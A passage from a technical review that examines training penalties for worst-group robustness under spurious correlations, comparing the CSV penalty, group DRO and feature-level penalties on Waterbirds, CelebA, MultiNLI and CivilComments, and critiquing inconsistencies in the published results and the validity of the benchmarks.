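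If λ is any larger, the second weight is negative. Yi and colleagues used λ = 5 for CelebA. As long as the loss is higher for blond men than for blond women, the men's weight is about 5.06 and the women's is about −4.06, which no population could have. Training can then lower the objective by making predictions for blond women worse, until the gap closes. Group DRO never does this, because its weights cannot be negative.

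### The algorithm

The gap in a class is the maximum over pairs of attribute values, so the training problem is to minimize a maximum:

min over θ of Σ_k p_k [ R_emp(f_θ) + λ · max over u of Σ_j u_j F_j^k(θ) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters and p_k is the share of class k. F^k lists the difference in average loss for every ordered pair of attribute values in the class, and the weights u are non-negative and add up to 1. With two backgrounds, the list contains the gap, its negative, and two zeros from pairing each background with itself. Maximizing over u puts all the weight on the gap.

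This choice can jump suddenly from one pair to another as the network changes. To smooth it, Yi and colleagues add an entropy term of strength ρ, which gives the weights a simple formula known as the softmax:

u_j = exp(F_j / ρ) / Σ_i exp(F_i / ρ)

With a gap of 0.40 and ρ = 0.2, the largest difference gets 78% of the weight. On the four standard data sets, however, ρ was 0.0001. At that value, the largest difference gets nearly all the weight unless the gap is below about 0.001, so there was hardly any smoothing.

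Each training step uses two batches of examples. The first is a uniform random sample, which gives an estimate of the average loss. The second contains each group equally often on average, and gives an estimate of F. Because a small batch gives a noisy estimate, the algorithm keeps a moving average:

new F = (1 − γ) · old F + γ · batch estimate

It then computes the softmax weights and updates the network. Without attribute labels, F compares pairs of individual examples within a class, and the second batch contains each class equally often.

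Yi and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for this algorithm, assuming that the loss and its gradient change smoothly with the parameters. If the algorithm takes T steps with γ = T^(−2/5) and a step size proportional to T^(−3/5), then at one of those steps the expected squared gradient of the smoothed objective is at most a constant times T^(−2/5). Making this bound ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many steps.

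A small gradient means the objective is nearly flat, which can happen far from the best solution. The theorem does not identify which step has the small gradient, and it does not cover performance on new data. Its constant also grows as 1/ρ², which is 100 million for ρ = 0.0001. So a small ρ keeps the smoothed objective close to the original but makes the guarantee very weak.

The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions. Yi and colleagues used the Adam and AdamW optimizers instead of plain gradient steps, and set γ to 0.9. They trained on Waterbirds for roughly 22,500 steps, and under the theorem, γ should be about 0.018 for a run of that length. For a fixed network, a moving average with γ = 0.9 lowers the variance of the batch estimates by only 18%, compared with 99% for γ = 0.018.

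### The 2023 results

Yi and colleagues (2023) started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for photographs and BERT for text. In the main comparison, all the methods that use attribute labels sampled the groups equally often for at least part of each step, and the methods without attribute labels did the same with the classes. The table gives the published worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Method | Attribute labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
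|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV penalty | Yes | 91.8 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.3 | 87.8 | 77.6 | 69.4 |
| IRM | Yes | 88.9 | 87.4 | 71.7 | 67.5 |
| Ordinary training, groups sampled equally | Yes | 85.6 | 87.9 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| CSV penalty | No | 76.9 | 81.2 | 70.8 | 68.7 |
| Penalty on variation within a class | No | 69.4 | 70.9 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary training, classes sampled equally | No | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 57.2 |

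The CSV penalty comes first in both halves of the table, but its lead on MultiNLI is a mistake. The published worst-group figures there for the CSV penalty and group DRO don't account for contradictions without negation words, which are the true worst group. The paper reports 77.1% on that group with the CSV penalty and 77.4% with group DRO, so group DRO did slightly better.

The other leads are uncertain because the tables have no error bars. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, the worst group for both methods, so the 3.5-point lead amounts to about six photographs. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the standard error of the difference would be about three points.

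Equal sampling accounts for much of the improvement over ordinary training. On Waterbirds, equal sampling alone raised worst-group accuracy from 58.1% to 87.9%, and the CSV penalty added only 0.7 points. On CelebA, equal sampling raised it from 41.8% to 85.6%, and the penalty added 6.2 points. The penalty can also partly replace equal sampling. When Yi and colleagues sampled uniformly on Waterbirds, the CSV penalty reached 86.0%, compared with 71.5% for group DRO. This makes sense because both the penalty and equal sampling give more weight to the rare groups.

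Without attribute labels, the penalty beat class-balanced training by 14.7 points on CelebA and 12.4 on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, it still left large differences between backgrounds of 17.3 points for landbirds and 14.2 for waterbirds. Yi and colleagues list the value of λ for each data set but don't say what data they used to choose it. If they used group labels, the method, like JTT, would need more information than the table shows.

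### Did the penalty reduce the gap?

The next table gives the gaps within classes in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies for each group. It then gives their average, weighted by the class frequencies in the training set. The last column is the highest error rate each model could have under a correlation shift.

| Data set and classes | Method | Gap in each class | Average gap | Highest error rate |
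|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (landbirds, waterbirds) | CSV penalty | 2.6, 0.8 | 2.2 | 9.7% |
| | Group DRO | 4.2, 2.4 | 3.8 | 12.2% |
| CelebA (dark, blond) | CSV penalty | 1.9, 0.5 | 1.7 | 7.9% |
| | Group DRO | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.5% |
| MultiNLI (contradiction, entailment, neutral) | CSV penalty | 18.2, 4.0, 2.7 | 8.3 | 21.6% |
| | Group DRO | 16.1, 2.8, 3.9 | 7.6 | 21.8% |
| CivilComments (non-toxic, toxic) | CSV penalty | 5.4, 10.7 | 6.0 | 14.1% |
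| | Group DRO | 5.8, 6.9 | 5.9 | 13.5% |

The CSV penalty gave a smaller average gap than group DRO only on Waterbirds. These are gaps in accuracy, but the penalty acts on gaps in cross-entropy, which may have been smaller.

On CelebA, the CSV penalty had better worst-group accuracy than group DRO but a larger average gap, so a smaller gap cannot explain its advantage. The two models differ mainly in their accuracy on each class. Averaged over men and women, the CSV penalty's model was right about 92% of blond people and 93% of dark-haired people, compared with 89% and 94.5% for group DRO. The worst group is blond for both models, so the CSV penalty has the better worst-group accuracy. But 85% of the people in CelebA have dark hair, so group DRO has the lower maximum error if only the correlation changes. A developer might get a similar trade-off between the classes just by lowering the threshold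 at which group DRO's model predicts "blond".

### No direct test of CSV

Yi and colleagues don't report the CSV of any trained model in the main experiments or the appendices. Their results therefore don't show that the penalty lowers CSV on new data, or that models with a lower estimated CSV lose less accuracy when the correlation changes.

They come closest in the linear model simulation described at the start. One part of the input reflects the label and another reflects the attribute. They measured how closely the model's weights on the second part align with the attribute's effect, on a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (complete alignment).

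| Method | Alignment with the attribute | Accuracy, correlation 0 | Accuracy, correlation −0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV penalty, attribute labels | 0.03 | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| CSV penalty, no attribute labels | 0.05 | 98.5% | 89.5% |
| IRM | 0.13 | 96.0% | 90.5% |
| Group DRO | 0.18 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Penalty on variation within a class | 0.89 | 92.5% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 88.5% | 27.2% |

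Models with low alignment did much better when the correlation reversed. But the figures for ordinary training cannot all be right if only the correlation changed. At a correlation of −0.99, the attribute is misleading in 99.5% of the examples, so the model must be right on only about 27% of those. At a correlation of 0, the attribute is misleading in half the examples. Even if the model got all the others right, its accuracy could not exceed about 64%, yet the table gives 88.5%. The figures for the penalty on variation have the same problem. Each figure is an average of five runs, so chance cannot explain such a large discrepancy.

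A second simulation used handwritten digits with colored foregrounds and backgrounds. Each digit had its own two colors in most of the training images, but the colors were random in the test images. As the share of training images with the usual colors rose from 80% to 99%, test accuracy fell from 96.1% to 63.8% with ordinary training and from 98.0% to 81.3% with the CSV penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty helps when the correlation is strong, but again there is no measured gap to compare with the loss of accuracy.

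### Penalties on the features

Later researchers have applied penalties to a network's features instead of its losses. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, first average the features of each group. The differences between backgrounds within a class give a spurious direction Δ_spur, and the differences between classes on the same background give a core direction Δ_core. The training loss is

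worst-group loss + λ_spur · L_spur − λ_core · L_core

The spurious term simplifies to

L_spur = average over classes j of ( β_j · Δ_spur ) / √( β_jᵀ Σ β_j )

where β_j contains the final layer's weights for class j and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The denominator is the standard deviation of the class score, so L_spur is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the background shifts the score. L_core has the same form, with Δ_core in place of Δ_spur.

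In the theoretical model, the worst-group error is usually Φ((L_spur − L_core)/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If L_spur is 1 and L_core is 3, the worst-group error is 15.9%. The group that the spurious direction helps has an error of 2.3%, which comes from reversing the sign of L_spur in the formula. If L_spur falls to 0, both error rates are 6.7% and the gap disappears.

This interpretation is weakened by how Park and colleagues define the spurious direction. Their formula uses the absolute difference in each feature, which discards the sign. Suppose one feature is higher by 1 on water and another is lower by 1. A score that adds the two features does not depend on the background, but the formula gives a shift of 2.

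Park and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 76.8% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments. On colored digits with a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% without the two feature terms and 72.8% with them. When one group was absent from training, their method scored 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%. They also plotted worst-group accuracy against L_spur, and accuracy tended to be lower when L_spur was higher. CSV lacks this kind of check, although the check concerns worst-group accuracy and not the rise in error after a shift.

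### A misleading alignment score

*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) presents a training penalty and tools for examining a network's features. For two classes, its alignment score is the squared cosine of the angle between the line joining the average features of the two classes and the line joining the average features for the two attribute values.

They warn that a correlation between class and attribute distorts this score. Suppose a network gives every waterbird the feature value 1 and every landbird 0, whatever the background. If the classes are equally common and 95% of each has its usual background, the average feature value is 0.95 for photographs on water and 0.05 for those on land. The two lines then point in the same direction, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 even though the features ignore the background. In one of their experiments, the score rose towards 1 during training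 while the difference between attribute values within each class shrank.

Their penalty acts on that difference within each class. With d features,

penalty = average over classes of ‖ average features on land − average features on water ‖² / d

This measure depends on the scale of the features, so Deng and colleagues advise against using it to compare architectures. Equal averages also do not guarantee equal losses, as the earlier example of waterbird scores shows.

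The algorithm uses a group's average from the current batch only if the batch contains at least two examples from that group. Otherwise it uses a stored average, which provides no gradient for the group. This is a practical problem for rare groups. If batches of 128 were sampled uniformly from the Waterbirds training set, only about 44% of them would contain two or more waterbirds on land.

Adding the penalty to group DRO gave the following worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

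| Data set | Group DRO | Group DRO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| CelebA, smiling, with gender and age as attributes | 55.7% | 68.3% |
| UrbanCars, with background and a nearby object as attributes | 74.1% | 87.5% |

The gains are small on the standard tasks and large on the two tasks with two spurious attributes. However, Deng and colleagues report the same figures, 74.1% and 87.5%, for both worst-group and average accuracy on UrbanCars. The two measures can be equal only if the classifier is equally accurate on every group, so there may be a copying error. On CelebA with ResNet-50, the within-class difference did not shrink, so the penalty's effect on it cannot explain the 0.5-point gain.

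In their most informative experiment, they tested what happens when someone reuses the features. They froze networks trained on CelebA and trained a new final layer on the original, biased data. With group DRO's features, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for features from ordinary training. With features trained using the penalty, it was 64.1%. A separate linear classifier predicted gender from the features with 92.5% accuracy before the penalty and 72.2% after it. Always answering "woman" would be right about 62% of the time, so the features still contained some information about gender.

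The protection did not last when Deng and colleagues trained the whole network in the ordinary way for 30 more passes through the data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% for group DRO and 44.4% for group DRO with the penalty. A developer who trains a model further on biased data should therefore measure the gap again, even if it was small before.

### How far the rankings carry over

The scores in these papers are not comparable. For group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, Park and colleagues report 78.6%, Yi and colleagues 87.8%, and Deng and colleagues 88.8%. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% after careful tuning. The scores for this one method vary by almost 13 points, far more than the 0.8 points by which the CSV penalty beat group DRO on this data set.

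Rankings also change between data sets. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) analyzed published results for 22 training methods. DFR ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as similar benchmarks do. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they compute

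K = log [ likelihood of the worst group's labels under a reweighted model / their likelihood under an ordinary model ]

A high K means the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task difficult. If a benchmark meets the third requirement, its agreement with other benchmarks should fall as the difference in K grows. The last column below shows how strong this effect is.

| Data set | K | Spread of accuracy across groups | Spread of scores across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
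|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

MultiNLI fails the third requirement, so its results are poor evidence of how well a method handles spurious correlations. Waterbirds has the highest agreement, but this may be partly because Bell and colleagues included Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. They argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels reinforce harmful views about gender.

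The case for the CSV penalty over group DRO therefore rests mainly on a lead of 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 2.3 points on CivilComments and six photographs on CelebA. That is too little evidence to predict which method would do better on other data, such as chest X-rays.

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers compute K for their own data and choose the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight data sets against the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. Their approach gave better worst-group accuracy on six of the eight, but the average gain was only about 0.35 points. Computing K also requires group labels, and a developer who has them can instead train models with several methods and compare the models' losses in each group on held-out data.
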